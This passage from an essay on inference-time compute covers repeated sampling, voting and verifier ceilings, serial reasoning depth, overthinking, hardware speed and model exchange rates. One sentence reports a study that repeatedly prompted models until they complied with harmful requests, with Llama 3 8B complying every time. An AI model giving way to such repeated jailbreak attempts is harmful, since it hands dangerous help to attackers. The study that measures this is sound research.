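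If each attempt at a problem has probability *p* of success, each further attempt multiplies the chance that all have failed by 1 − *p*, so that chance shrinks exponentially. Average coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, improves much more slowly. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from Brown and colleagues' data on MATH, a set of competition problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right 27 percent of the time on average. If it had a 27 percent chance on every problem, ten attempts at each would solve 96 percent of them. Ten attempts actually solve 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

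Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out how such differences in difficulty shape the average curve. Suppose, for simplicity, that the problems have values of *p* spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share still unsolved after *k* attempts is then

∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)^*k* d*p* = 1/(*k* + 1).

After nine attempts, a tenth of the problems remain unsolved, and after 99, a hundredth do, so cutting the failures tenfold takes about ten times as many attempts. This relationship, in which failures shrink as a fixed power of the number of attempts, is called a power law. It arises because the early attempts solve the easier problems, and those that remain have a tiny *p*.

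More generally, if the density of problems near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1), the negative logarithm of average coverage falls in proportion to *k*^(−*b*). When coverage is high, this logarithm is almost equal to the share of problems still unsolved. The even spread has *b* = 1. With *b* = 0.3, many more of the problems are very hard, and halving the unsolved share takes about ten times as many attempts.

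Schaeffer and colleagues found both patterns in the Pythia models' attempts at 128 MATH problems, with exponential improvement on each problem and a power law in the average. Their account also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception when Hughes and colleagues (2024) repeatedly tried to get AI models to comply with harmful requests. Llama 3 8B complied with every request within the allowed number of attempts, so it had no tail of very hard cases, and its success curve rose faster than a power law.

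### Finding an answer and recognising it

The tests in SWE-bench Lite identified successful attempts automatically. A person who wants the answer to a maths problem usually has no such test, so Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing among the attempts at MATH problems. They took the most common answer, the answer scored highest by a reward model (a model trained to rate responses), or the winner of a vote weighted by the reward model's scores.

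All three selection methods stopped improving at around 100 attempts. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems it answered correctly at least once, rose from 82.9 to 98.44 percent. The selection method that gained most went only from 40.50 to 41.41 percent, and at 10,000 attempts all three still returned a right answer for fewer than half of the problems.

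The rare right answers seem mostly to have come from sound reasoning rather than lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues checked this on easier, grade-school problems by reading 105 solutions that ended in the right number. More than 90 percent of them reached it by valid steps, so a better judge would have had valid reasoning to recognise.

### What voting can do

The classic argument for voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. The argument assumes that an odd number of independent voters choose between two answers, and that each is right with the same probability. If that probability is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 1 as voters are added. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, the majority of three voters is right 64.8 percent of the time, and the majority of 101 is right about 98 percent of the time. But if each voter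 is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 2 percent of the time.

Attempts at a maths problem can produce many different answers, so the right answer can win a vote without a majority. If it appears in 20 percent of attempts, it will win as long as no single wrong answer is as common. But if one wrong answer appears in 30 percent of attempts and the other wrong answers are scattered, the right answer will win a vote among 100 attempts only about 7 percent of the time. A single attempt would be better, with a 20 percent chance of being right. With 1,000 attempts, the common wrong answer wins practically every time.

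Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call this limit the *modal ceiling*. As attempts increase, the accuracy of voting approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer, or mode, is right. To measure it, they had a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, attempt each of 500 MATH problems 256 times. A single attempt was right about 27 percent of the time. Voting raised accuracy to 45 percent by about 64 attempts and barely improved it after that, while coverage reached 88 percent.

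Voting did better here than Condorcet's condition would suggest. The model was right more than half the time on only 20 percent of the problems. In more than half of the cases that voting got right, fewer than half of the attempts gave the right answer, but it still won because the wrong attempts were spread across different answers.

Bay and Yearick also describe a *correlation ceiling*, which has nothing to do with which answer wins. It concerns how precisely repeated attempts estimate a model's average accuracy on a benchmark. If the results of attempts at the same problem have correlation *ρ*, then *n* of them are worth only

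*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent attempts, a number that never exceeds 1/*ρ*. In Brown and colleagues' data *ρ* was about 0.4 to 0.6, so 10,000 attempts at one problem were worth about two. Almost all of this correlation comes from differences in difficulty between problems. A pollster who interviews the same household over and over has a similar difficulty in learning about a country.

The correlation ceiling does not limit coverage. Bay and Yearick compared five separate runs of the same model on the same problems and found that the dependence between attempts within a problem was close to zero, about 0.0007. Repeated attempts at one problem can therefore keep finding new right answers as long as *p* is above zero.

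### How often the vote is wrong

Voting can raise average accuracy even while making a right answer less likely on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew at least 64 attempts from each of two small models on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions. Compared with a single attempt, a vote over 64 lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7 percent for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama, because the gains were rarer than the losses but larger. Agreement among attempts was also a poor sign that the vote was right. When at least three-quarters of Qwen's attempts agreed, their answer was right only 52.5 percent of the time.

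These models are weak, and Llama was barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Newer models have a smaller gap between finding the right answer and choosing it. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested three open long-reasoning models on 150 questions from recent mathematics contests. A vote over 16 attempts was right in 78.4 percent of cases, and at least one of the 16 was right in 87.7 percent. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the attempts only 43 percent of the time, so even a perfect judge of those attempts could have corrected fewer than half of the errors.

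Ma and Zhang then collected eight further responses and let them overrule the vote if enough of them agreed on a different answer. Responses from the same model rarely changed anything. Having the model write programs to calculate the answer worked better. When at least six programs had to agree, they corrected 2.59 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. A more accurate model's responses corrected up to 9 errors per 100, but combining them with the weaker model's 16 attempts was never clearly better than using the stronger model's eight responses alone.

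Frontier models also repeat their mistakes. Bahuguna cites Zhang and colleagues (2026), who found that GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten finance questions correctly, but that 60 percent of their errors were highly consistent when the question was reworded. In medicine, *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports that when all eight candidate answers agreed, they were wrong 13 to 22 percent of the time on three standard tests and 79 percent of the time on MedXpertQA, the hardest test.

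When the medical researchers challenged these unanimous answers with an instruction to play devil's advocate, none of 746 changed. Supplying documents with evidence against the answer overturned 14 to 26.5 percent of the wrong ones, depending on the test, and only 3.3 to 5.5 percent of the right ones. The extra thinking helped when it came with new information. Polling different models can also bring in something new, but they share errors too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent.

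### Verifiers that pass wrong answers

Unlike a vote, a verifier can pick out a right answer that appears only once. But most verifiers sometimes pass a wrong answer, and more attempts give them more chances to do so.

If the model with *p* = 0.001 is paired with a verifier that passes every right answer and 1 percent of wrong ones, a thousand attempts will include, on average, one right answer and about ten wrong answers that pass. A passing answer is therefore right only about 9 percent of the time, and a million attempts would give the same proportion. A stronger model that solves the problem half the time does far better with a single unchecked attempt. The verifier has to be more accurate when right answers are rarer. For the weak model's passing answers to be right even half the time, it could pass no more than about one wrong answer in a thousand.

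Iyengar gives the general formula. Let *τ* be the probability that the verifier passes a right answer and *f* the probability that it passes a wrong one. Each attempt passes with probability *s* = *τp* + *f*(1 − *p*). If the system returns a random answer from those that passed, its chance of being right after *N* attempts is

(*τp*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

The first factor is the share of passing answers that are right, and it doesn't depend on *N*. The second is the chance that at least one answer passes, which approaches 1 as attempts increase. More attempts can therefore bring the product closer to the first factor but never above it.

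Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found such ceilings in programming. They used the few tests in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, to choose among attempts, then ran the chosen programs through HumanEval+, which has many more tests. One program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers, but passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers. Programs that passed the original tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models, and several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, even with unlimited attempts.

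A wrong answer that looks right can also do more harm than no answer. In one comparison, Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a faulty program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good. Under that assumption, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they tested, even if computation was free. The models solve easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go to hard tasks, where a program that passes the tests is more likely to be faulty.

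The same pattern appears in mathematics. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), human experts re-marked solutions that an automatic verifier had passed. On problems that needed two attempts to produce both a pass and a failure, they judged 28 percent of these solutions wrong. That rose to 35 percent on problems that needed three or four attempts, and 49 percent on those that needed five to eight. Passes that come only after repeated attempts therefore most need rechecking.

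Across 17 models on HumanEval, Iyengar later found that stronger models' wrong programs were more likely to pass the tests. Only 1.5 percent of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs passed, compared with 31 percent of GPT-4o's. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' result, because stronger models write far fewer wrong programs. If, for illustration, GPT-4o were right 90 percent of the time and Vicuna 10 percent, about 3 percent of GPT-4o's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 12 percent of Vicuna's.

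### More checking by the same judges

When there are no tests, developers often ask another model to judge the answers. If the judge is unreliable, they can ask it several times and take the majority verdict. Iyengar shows that, with many attempts at the problem, majority voting helps only if it raises the pass rate of right answers by a larger factor than that of wrong ones.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, using nine judgements instead of one changed the final success rate by only −0.3 to +0.1 percentage points. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight model judges, so asking again mostly repeated the mistake. The judges' errors were less consistent on a larger set of GPQA science questions, where using nine judgements instead of one raised the success rate by 1.2 points with four attempts per question and 4.8 points with 64.

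The correlation formula also applies to judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten model judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Errors were more correlated among the most accurate judges, at 0.56. Repeated judgements by a single model can be worse still. When *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) used majority votes to check steps in mathematical solutions, GPT-OSS 20B's score on one set of altered items fell from 76 to 32 percent. Voting helped more after a model had been trained for the task, when it had fewer systematic errors for voting to reinforce.

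### Which hard problems have a good check

The value of repeated attempts depends heavily on whether the problem has a *sound* verifier, meaning one that never passes a wrong answer, and on how much effort each check takes.

| Kind of problem | Usual check | Can a wrong answer pass? | Cost of a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring a large number | Multiplying the factors | No | Very low |
| Proving a formally stated theorem | Proof checker | No | Low |
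| Programming | Test suite | Yes, if the tests have gaps | Low |
| Exam questions without an answer key | Vote or model judge | Yes, often | Low to moderate |
| New theory in ordinary prose | Expert reading | Yes | High |
| Experimental science | Experiment | Yes, by chance or bad design | High |

With a sound verifier, success rises with coverage, whether the right answer comes once in ten attempts or once in a million. This is one reason proof checkers such as Lean are useful to AI systems that do mathematics. Soundness matters more here than never rejecting a right answer, because a system that can make more attempts can usually produce another right answer. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 35 of 122 programming problems rejected some correct solutions, yet coverage on such problems still rose with more attempts. When there is only one attempt, rejecting a right answer means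 failing the problem. In Iyengar's analysis of software repairs, filtering single attempts through a model judge cut the success rate from 32.5 to 25.1 percent.

Theoretical work outside formal mathematics usually lacks a sound verifier. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a method for economic theory in which one AI system proposes results and another tries to refute them. The second system finds real errors but also raises false alarms, and a person has to tell them apart. A result that survives may still contain errors the second system has not yet found, and that system would miss a mistaken assumption it shares with the first.

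Even a reliable check can be impractical to use on thousands of attempts. In *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical model of discovery by AI, verification limits progress when checking candidates takes far more resources than generating them. Wrong results that pass the check can also lead later attempts to repeat the error. At *p* = 0.001, an expert who needs an hour to check each attempt would spend an average of a thousand hours, about half a working year, finding one right answer, however quickly the attempts were generated.

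## Thinking longer or faster in a single line

Repeated attempts all start from scratch. If a thousand copies of a mathematician work separately for an hour, none gets past the first hour of work, whereas one mathematician working for a thousand hours can build on earlier results. With a good enough memory, the single mathematician can also do everything the copies do, one copy's work after another, but finishes later. The copies can match the single mathematician only when the work can be split into parts that don't depend on each other.

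### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out how much a small indivisible part matters. Suppose a share *s* of a job consists of steps that must follow one another, and *N* workers divide the rest perfectly. Compared with one worker, they finish faster by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*).

If the serial share *s* is 10 percent, ten workers are 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred are 9.2 times as fast and a thousand are 9.9 times as fast. No number of workers can be more than ten times as fast, because adding workers doesn't shorten the serial tenth. But one worker who thinks and acts a thousand times faster finishes the whole job in a thousandth of the time.

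Amdahl's law applies to a job of fixed size. John Gustafson noted in 1988 that people who get more processors usually take on bigger jobs, and that the extra work can often be done in parallel. Similarly, a university that hires a thousand more mathematicians can work on a thousand more problems, but it may not get any one proof much sooner.

### Eighty trillion squarings

Some jobs seem to be almost entirely serial. In 1999 the cryptographer Ron Rivest published a puzzle called LCS35, whose solution would reveal a hidden message. The solver starts with 2, squares it, divides by a fixed number more than 600 digits long, and keeps the remainder, then repeats these steps on each new remainder, for nearly 80 trillion squarings in all. If the fixed number were 143, the sequence would begin 2, 4, 16, 113, 42, 48. Nobody knows how to find the millionth remainder without first finding the 999,999th,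 so a second computer can't work on later steps while the first does the earlier ones.

Rivest expected the puzzle to last 35 years, even if the solver kept switching to faster machines. The Belgian programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in April 2019, after running an ordinary desktop computer for about three and a half years at roughly 700,000 squarings a second. Another team, using a chip configured for the purpose, was on course to finish the calculation in about two months. Using a thousand of Fabrot's computers would have saved very little time, because they could share only the arithmetic inside each squaring.

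Rivest could get the answer in a few thousand steps, because he knew the two prime numbers whose product is the fixed number, and they give a shortcut. Anyone who discovered a fast way to find such primes from their product could do the same, and nobody has proved that no such method exists.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition of a serial problem from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need. A problem is parallel if a circuit can solve it with a number of parts that grows no faster than a power of the input's length, and a depth that grows no faster than a power of that length's logarithm. Depth is the longest chain of parts in which each waits for the one before. All other problems are inherently serial. Most complexity theorists believe that some problems solvable in a reasonable number of steps are inherently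 serial, but this is unproven. If they are right, predicting the motion of colliding particles is serial, and so is computing the output of a large circuit in which each gate depends on earlier ones.

Liu and colleagues hypothesize that progress in reasoning, decision-making and simulation requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. For mathematics, they argue by analogy, comparing how the steps of a solution depend on one another to how the gates of a circuit do. They concede that a problem can be serial in the worst case and still have a parallel method for most cases that arise in practice, or a parallel approximation that is good enough.

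### Why writing out reasoning adds steps

The transformer network inside a language model processes tokens in parallel through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer updates a set of numbers for every token, using what the layer below computed for that token and earlier ones. Information only moves up the stack, so the model performs the same limited number of sequential steps before writing a token whether the question is easy or hard. A longer prompt adds parallel computation but no sequential steps. The model can take more steps by writing more tokens, because each one goes back in at the bottom of the stack and the next pass can build on it.

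In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) put upper bounds on how many operations, such as additions and multiplications, Google's Gemma 3 models can perform one after another for each token. The bound is 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. Making the model 27 times larger therefore raises the bound only 2.6 times, whereas writing ten thousand tokens of reasoning can multiply it by up to ten thousand.

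He, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Ceiling of a Task* that a transformer's accuracy is limited without its written reasoning. The limit for each task is the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth and moderate size can reach. If the reasoning is replaced with text that doesn't depend on it, such as filler words, the model cannot exceed this limit, however it was trained. When a model does beat the limit, no fixed-depth computation can write its reasoning, even approximately.

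To test this, He and colleagues trained small transformers to combine a sequence of rotations, each drawn from a set of 60. Models that wrote down the running result after every rotation were right every time on sequences of up to 128 rotations. With filler in place of the running results, models were right 1.5 to 1.9 percent of the time, about the same as guessing (1.7 percent). Models that learned to answer without writing anything could track about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

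The claim that accuracy on long sequences must fall to chance depends on another unproved but widely held belief, that circuits of fixed depth are weaker than circuits whose depth grows slowly with the input. Also, only a machine of fixed depth has to do the task serially. A crowd could combine the 128 rotations in neighbouring pairs, then combine the 64 results in the same way, and finish in seven rounds, whereas Rivest's squarings can't be arranged like this.

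Nobody knows the limit on real mathematics, but the written reasoning clearly matters. Erasing it lowered four open models' accuracy on the MATH-500 competition problems by 52 to 60 percentage points. The larger models solved more problems without it, up to 33 percent, but the share of problems that depended on it stayed about the same.

A model can't always get around this by writing tersely, either. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) considers a simplified transformer that can pass forward only a limited amount of information at a time. To work out whether two points in a network are connected, the transformer must write a number of tokens at least proportional to the number of links. Many questions don't need such tracing. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a review of more than 100 papers in which written reasoning helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic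 problems, and made little difference or did some harm on questions of knowledge and common sense.

### One long chain against many short ones

If a problem needs serial steps, many short attempts should be a poor substitute for one long one. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, proved this for the task of deciding which of two targets in a network is connected to a given starting point. Exactly one is connected, so guessing is right half the time. A transformer can solve every case with one chain of reasoning whose length grows as some power of the network's size. The accuracy of a vote among chains of fixed length stays close to 50 percent, even if the number of chains grows as a power of the network's size. The proof assumes that fixed-depth circuits cannot do everything a computer with very little memory can.

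Since this compares two extremes, Mirtaheri and colleagues also studied a searcher that learns about the network only by asking for the neighbours of one point at a time. On two separate paths of length *L*, *L* − 1 questions are always enough. A searcher limited to (*L* − 2)/2 questions is right exactly half the time, and taking a majority vote over many such searches does not improve on that. In a network with many junctions, the number of short searches needed for a reliable vote grows exponentially with the number of junctions. The researchers acknowledge that it is an open question how closely real transformers resemble this searcher.

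Their small trained transformers behaved much as the theory predicts. On networks with five stages, a model that wrote out its whole search, including wrong turns, always found a valid route. A model trained to write only the shortest route failed on essentially all of them. It couldn't distinguish good turns from bad ones before following them, so it succeeded as often as random turns would, which is once in 768 attempts at five stages and a quarter as often with each added stage. With a checker that recognises a valid route, an even chance of success takes about 530 attempts at five stages and about 8,500 at seven. Once the chains of thought were long enough to complete the search, making them longer helped little, and more attempts were a better use of computation.

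On ordinary benchmarks the comparison is less clear. Liu and colleagues cite work by Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) in which longer reasoning beat majority voting on four sets of maths problems, given the same number of tokens. Some of that gap arises because voting often fails to select a correct answer that appears among the attempts.

Another way to lengthen the work is to have a model criticise its own answer and revise it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, give a formula for when this pays. If a model starts with accuracy *p*, and revision corrects a fraction *r* of its wrong answers but spoils a fraction *d* of its right ones, accuracy changes by

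(1 − *p*)*r* − *pd*.

With *r* at 10 percent and *d* at 5 percent, revision helps only a model that is right less than two-thirds of the time. In tests on 60 maths problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 46 with one attempt and 48 after revision. Choosing among three attempts gave 52, at nearly twice the cost of revising. When the same model reviewed its own progress during office-style tasks in apps, its success rate fell from 49 to 34 percent.

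Revision often stalls because a model keeps reusing what it has already written. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods of repeated revision with three models on maths and games. On average, 54 percent of runs settled within four rounds on a set of answers that they then seldom left. Switching randomly between models from round to round cut this share by about 21 percentage points and let revision solve more problems than the same number of independent attempts. But switching also made runs abandon right answers more often, so final accuracy improved only when the researchers gradually returned to the strongest model. Revision does better in some other tasks, such as image generation, where *UniT* (2026) found that four rounds matched ten separate attempts, not counting the work of choosing among those attempts.

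### When longer reasoning goes wrong

If each step of an argument is right 99 percent of the time and any error ruins the result, a hundred-step argument succeeds only 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it succeeds 90 percent of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that making each step slightly more reliable therefore lets a model complete much longer tasks. They also found that models make more mistakes when the text already contains their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but it was smaller in models that reasoned before acting.

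Real reasoning is less fragile than the arithmetic suggests because a model can correct its mistakes, but a wrong start makes this harder. *ParaThinker* (2025) took the openings of failed solutions to contest problems and had the same small model continue from them. The longer the flawed opening, up to 1,600 tokens, the less often the model recovered, even though it had plenty of room left to continue. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) traces such failures to an early wrong assumption that the model builds on without questioning. Models can also change course too readily. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a study by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which wrong answers contained 418 percent more switches of approach than right ones.

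*An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026) connects these limits to training through a mathematical analysis of a simplified learner. If the learner's training tasks were too similar, the step it repeats has a systematic error. Repeating the step helps at first, but then amplifies the error. More varied training delays this turning point, so in this model the quality of the step determines how many repetitions are worthwhile.

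In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which more reasoning lowers accuracy. In one, the model reads a passage of irrelevant probabilities and must say how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little reasoning and right 85 to 90 percent of the time with more. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 percent on its shortest answers to 30 percent on its longest. On standard arithmetic tests, the models did not get worse as their reasoning got longer.

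Other studies also report falling accuracy on ordinary problems. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted DeepSeek-R1's answers to MATH-500 problems by length. Fairly short answers were right 93 percent of the time, and the longest tenth 44 percent. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the longest tenth was only a few points less accurate than the best group. Hard problems produce long answers, so a decline like DeepSeek-R1's doesn't show that length caused the errors. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) controlled for this by comparing answers to the same question, and the shortest were still right more often, by up to 34.5 points. But an attempt may also run long because it has already gone wrong.

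The cleanest test is to let a model keep reasoning just after it has reached a right answer. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, did this at 379 places in a small model's reasoning, with four fresh continuations from each. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, and at 348 of the places the model never lost the answer. They also found that average accuracy among answers still in progress falls as the token count rises because easy problems finish and drop out. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, the answers still in progress improved by 8.5 percentage points for the small model and 20 for a larger one.

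Zhou and colleagues' models would have gained only about two points if each answer had been stopped at its best moment, which would require knowing the right answer. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking in Reasoning* (2026) reports a larger loss from reasoning past that moment, 5.6 to 13.4 points across six models, though some of that may come from picking the highest of many noisy measurements. On present evidence, extra reasoning on ordinary problems is more often wasted than harmful. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) finds that errors become less consistent as reasoning gets longer, which should make them easier to outvote across repeated attempts.

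### Chess players with more time

Chess offers similar evidence about people. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan studied positions from millions of games, all with so few pieces left that computers have solved them completely. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They tried to predict blunders from the player's rating, the time left on the clock and the difficulty of the position, which they measured mainly by the share of legal moves that were blunders. Difficulty predicted blunders much better than rating or time did. In some positions, stronger players even blundered more often than weaker ones.

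Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022) found that professional chess players' faster moves were better on average. This doesn't show that extra time is unhelpful, because players choose how long to think, and they think longest when they are in trouble. The finding that a language model's shorter answers are more often right is ambiguous in the same way. Time limits give better evidence because the organisers set them. Chabris and Hearst (2003) compared grandmasters' games at different speeds and found more and larger mistakes in rapid games than in slow ones.

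Gobet and Simon (1996) examined exhibitions in which the world champion Garry Kasparov played about half a dozen strong opponents at once. He performed only about 100 rating points below his usual level. If he had a sixth of his normal time per move, he lost roughly 40 points each time his thinking time halved, similar to what a strong chess engine gains from each doubling. At that rate, a player 1,000 points weaker would need 25 doublings, or 33 million times as long per move, to catch up. Weaker players may gain more from each doubling, as weaker engines do, but even at 100 points per doubling they would need a thousand times as long. Gobet and Simon concluded that a grandmaster's strength comes mostly from recognising patterns and much less from calculating ahead.

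### How fast a model can run

People speak at about three tokens a second, though they presumably think faster than they talk. In 2025 most commercial services ran leading models at roughly 50 to 200 tokens a second, and the chip company Cerebras ran an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, at about 3,000. Those speeds are roughly 17 to 1,000 times as fast as human speech. The advantage is smaller than the difference in hardware speed, since transistors switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, because a model needs many operations and a lot of reading from memory to produce each token.

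The main obstacle to speed is usually reading from memory. To write one token, the hardware has to read every parameter the token uses. A model that uses all of its 70 billion parameters for each token, at one byte each, has to read 70 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 chip reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, enough for about 48 tokens. Eight chips sharing the work could write about 380 tokens a second if they lost no time exchanging results after each layer. Cerebras speeds up reading by building chips the size of a dinner plate, with memory right beside the processors. Developers can also have a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check in a single pass, which works well when the text is predictable.

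Each time a processor reads a model's settings, it can use them for many users at once, so a company can run a hundred copies of a model for much less than a hundred times the cost of one. It has no comparable way to make one copy a hundred times faster. Processors have also sped up slowly. Intel sold a 3-gigahertz chip in 2002, and two decades later the fastest ordinary chips ran at about twice that speed, because higher speeds produce too much heat. The economics of hardware therefore favour parallel thinking, even for problems that need serial thinking.

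Thinking faster also doesn't speed up physical processes. If a chemist spends nine-tenths of a project thinking and one-tenth waiting for reactions, thinking a thousand times faster makes the project 9.9 times as fast, by the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law. If waiting takes half the time, the gain is less than twofold. The chemist can run several reactions at once, or choose experiments so well that fewer are needed, but choosing well takes judgement as well as speed. A mathematician has little to wait for, because a computer can check a formal proof about as readily as it can run the mind that wrote it.

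## A weaker model with more computation against a stronger model

The most direct way to measure an exchange rate between two models is to give them the same problems and vary how much computation each may use. If the stronger model scores 60 percent at one dollar per problem and the weaker one needs eight dollars per problem to match it, the exchange rate at that score is eight to one.

The result depends partly on how the tester measures the budget. A transformer does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it writes, so a model with 10 billion parameters can write ten tokens with the computation a 100-billion-parameter model uses for one. If both models can write the same number of tokens, the larger one gets ten times as much computation. Comparing them by price avoids this imbalance, but prices also include the seller's profit and change from month to month.

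### Matching a model fourteen times larger

Charlie Snell and colleagues published the best-known early version of this test in 2024. They gave a small Google model extra inference compute on competition problems from the MATH benchmark and compared it with a model about 14 times larger that answered once. The small model could use the extra compute to search among possible solutions with a reward model or to revise its own answers.

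To make the comparison fair, they counted the cost of training as well. Suppose the small model has *N* parameters, learns from *D* tokens of text and writes *T* tokens over its working life. Training takes about 6*ND* operations and use takes about 2*NT*. A model *M* times larger, with the same training text and the same amount of use, takes *M* times as many of both. For the same total, the small model can write more tokens by a factor of

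*M* + 3(*M* − 1)*D*/*T*.

With *M* = 14, a model that generates a tenth as many tokens as it was trained on can use about 400 times as much inference for the same total compute. If it generates ten times as many tokens as it was trained on, the factor drops to about 18. Extra inference is therefore more worthwhile for a model that will get little use, as Jones also found in Hex.

Snell and colleagues found that the small model could beat the larger one on easy and intermediate problems, where it already had some chance of being right. On the hardest problems, extra inference barely helped, and the computation was better used for a larger model. The models predate routine training for long reasoning, so the figures are out of date. But the failure on hard problems is still expected mathematically, because repeated attempts add little when each one has almost no chance of success.

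The philosopher Toby Ord offers a general exchange rate in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Drawing on Jones's work and on estimates by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson (2023) of the research group Epoch AI, he suggests that ten times more inference often improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pretraining. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. As a rule of thumb, Ord adds up orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

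effective orders of magnitude = orders of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of inference.

By this rule, matching a model with ten times as much pretraining takes about 27 times as much inference, and matching one with a hundred times as much takes about 720. The rate varies a lot by task. Ord expects extra inference to help most on tasks where someone can check the answer objectively and on tasks that take people a long time. He warns that many methods of adding inference plateau, and that the rule no longer applies once they do.

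### Crossover curves

A simple example shows how plateaus and exchange rates are related. In it, a small model costs one cent per attempt, a large model costs ten cents, and a perfect checker recognises right answers. The small model succeeds on 20 percent of its attempts at each problem in one half of the set, and never succeeds on the other half. The large model succeeds on 40 percent of its attempts at any problem.

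| Budget per problem | Small model solves | Large model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 34% | Cannot afford an attempt |
| 10 cents | 45% | 40% |
| 20 cents | 49% | 64% |

The small model is the better choice for budgets up to ten cents. The large one is better at twenty cents, and the small one can never exceed 50 percent. The budget at which the large model overtakes the small one is called the crossover point.

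In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) found such crossovers in models built for self-driving cars. Working at the robotaxi company Waymo, they trained transformers on about 447,000 hours of driving to predict, from five seconds of traffic, how vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians will move over the next eleven seconds. They had three models of different sizes each generate between 8 and 1,024 possible futures for a scene, then grouped similar futures together and kept six. One of their measures was how close the best of the six came to what really happened.

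All three models improved as they generated more futures, but with diminishing returns. Each was the best choice only over a certain range of inference compute, beyond which the next larger model did better for the same computation. Voting on maths problems was held back by the need to pick a single answer, but the scoring here counts the best of six predictions. A likelier reason for the limit is that more samples only give a fuller picture of the probabilities the model already assigns. If it gives a cyclist's left turn a very low probability, even a thousand samples may leave that turn out of the final six.

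Choosing the best model for each compute budget gives better results than using any single model throughout. As in Hex, the exchange rate for a whole family of models can therefore look steadier than the rate for any one of them. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest sampling more for difficult driving scenes, such as a busy junction, than for easy ones, such as an empty street.

### Successive generations on the same tests

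Few published comparisons of weaker and stronger models hold the budget fixed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did so when estimating cyber time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task a model completes with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need.

According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the horizon for 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, under a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens. That is nearly a sixfold increase per year, and later models exceeded the projected trend. Larger token allowances can't explain this growth, since the limit was fixed. But newer models may use more of the allowance or do more computation per token, so some of the gain may come from more computation.

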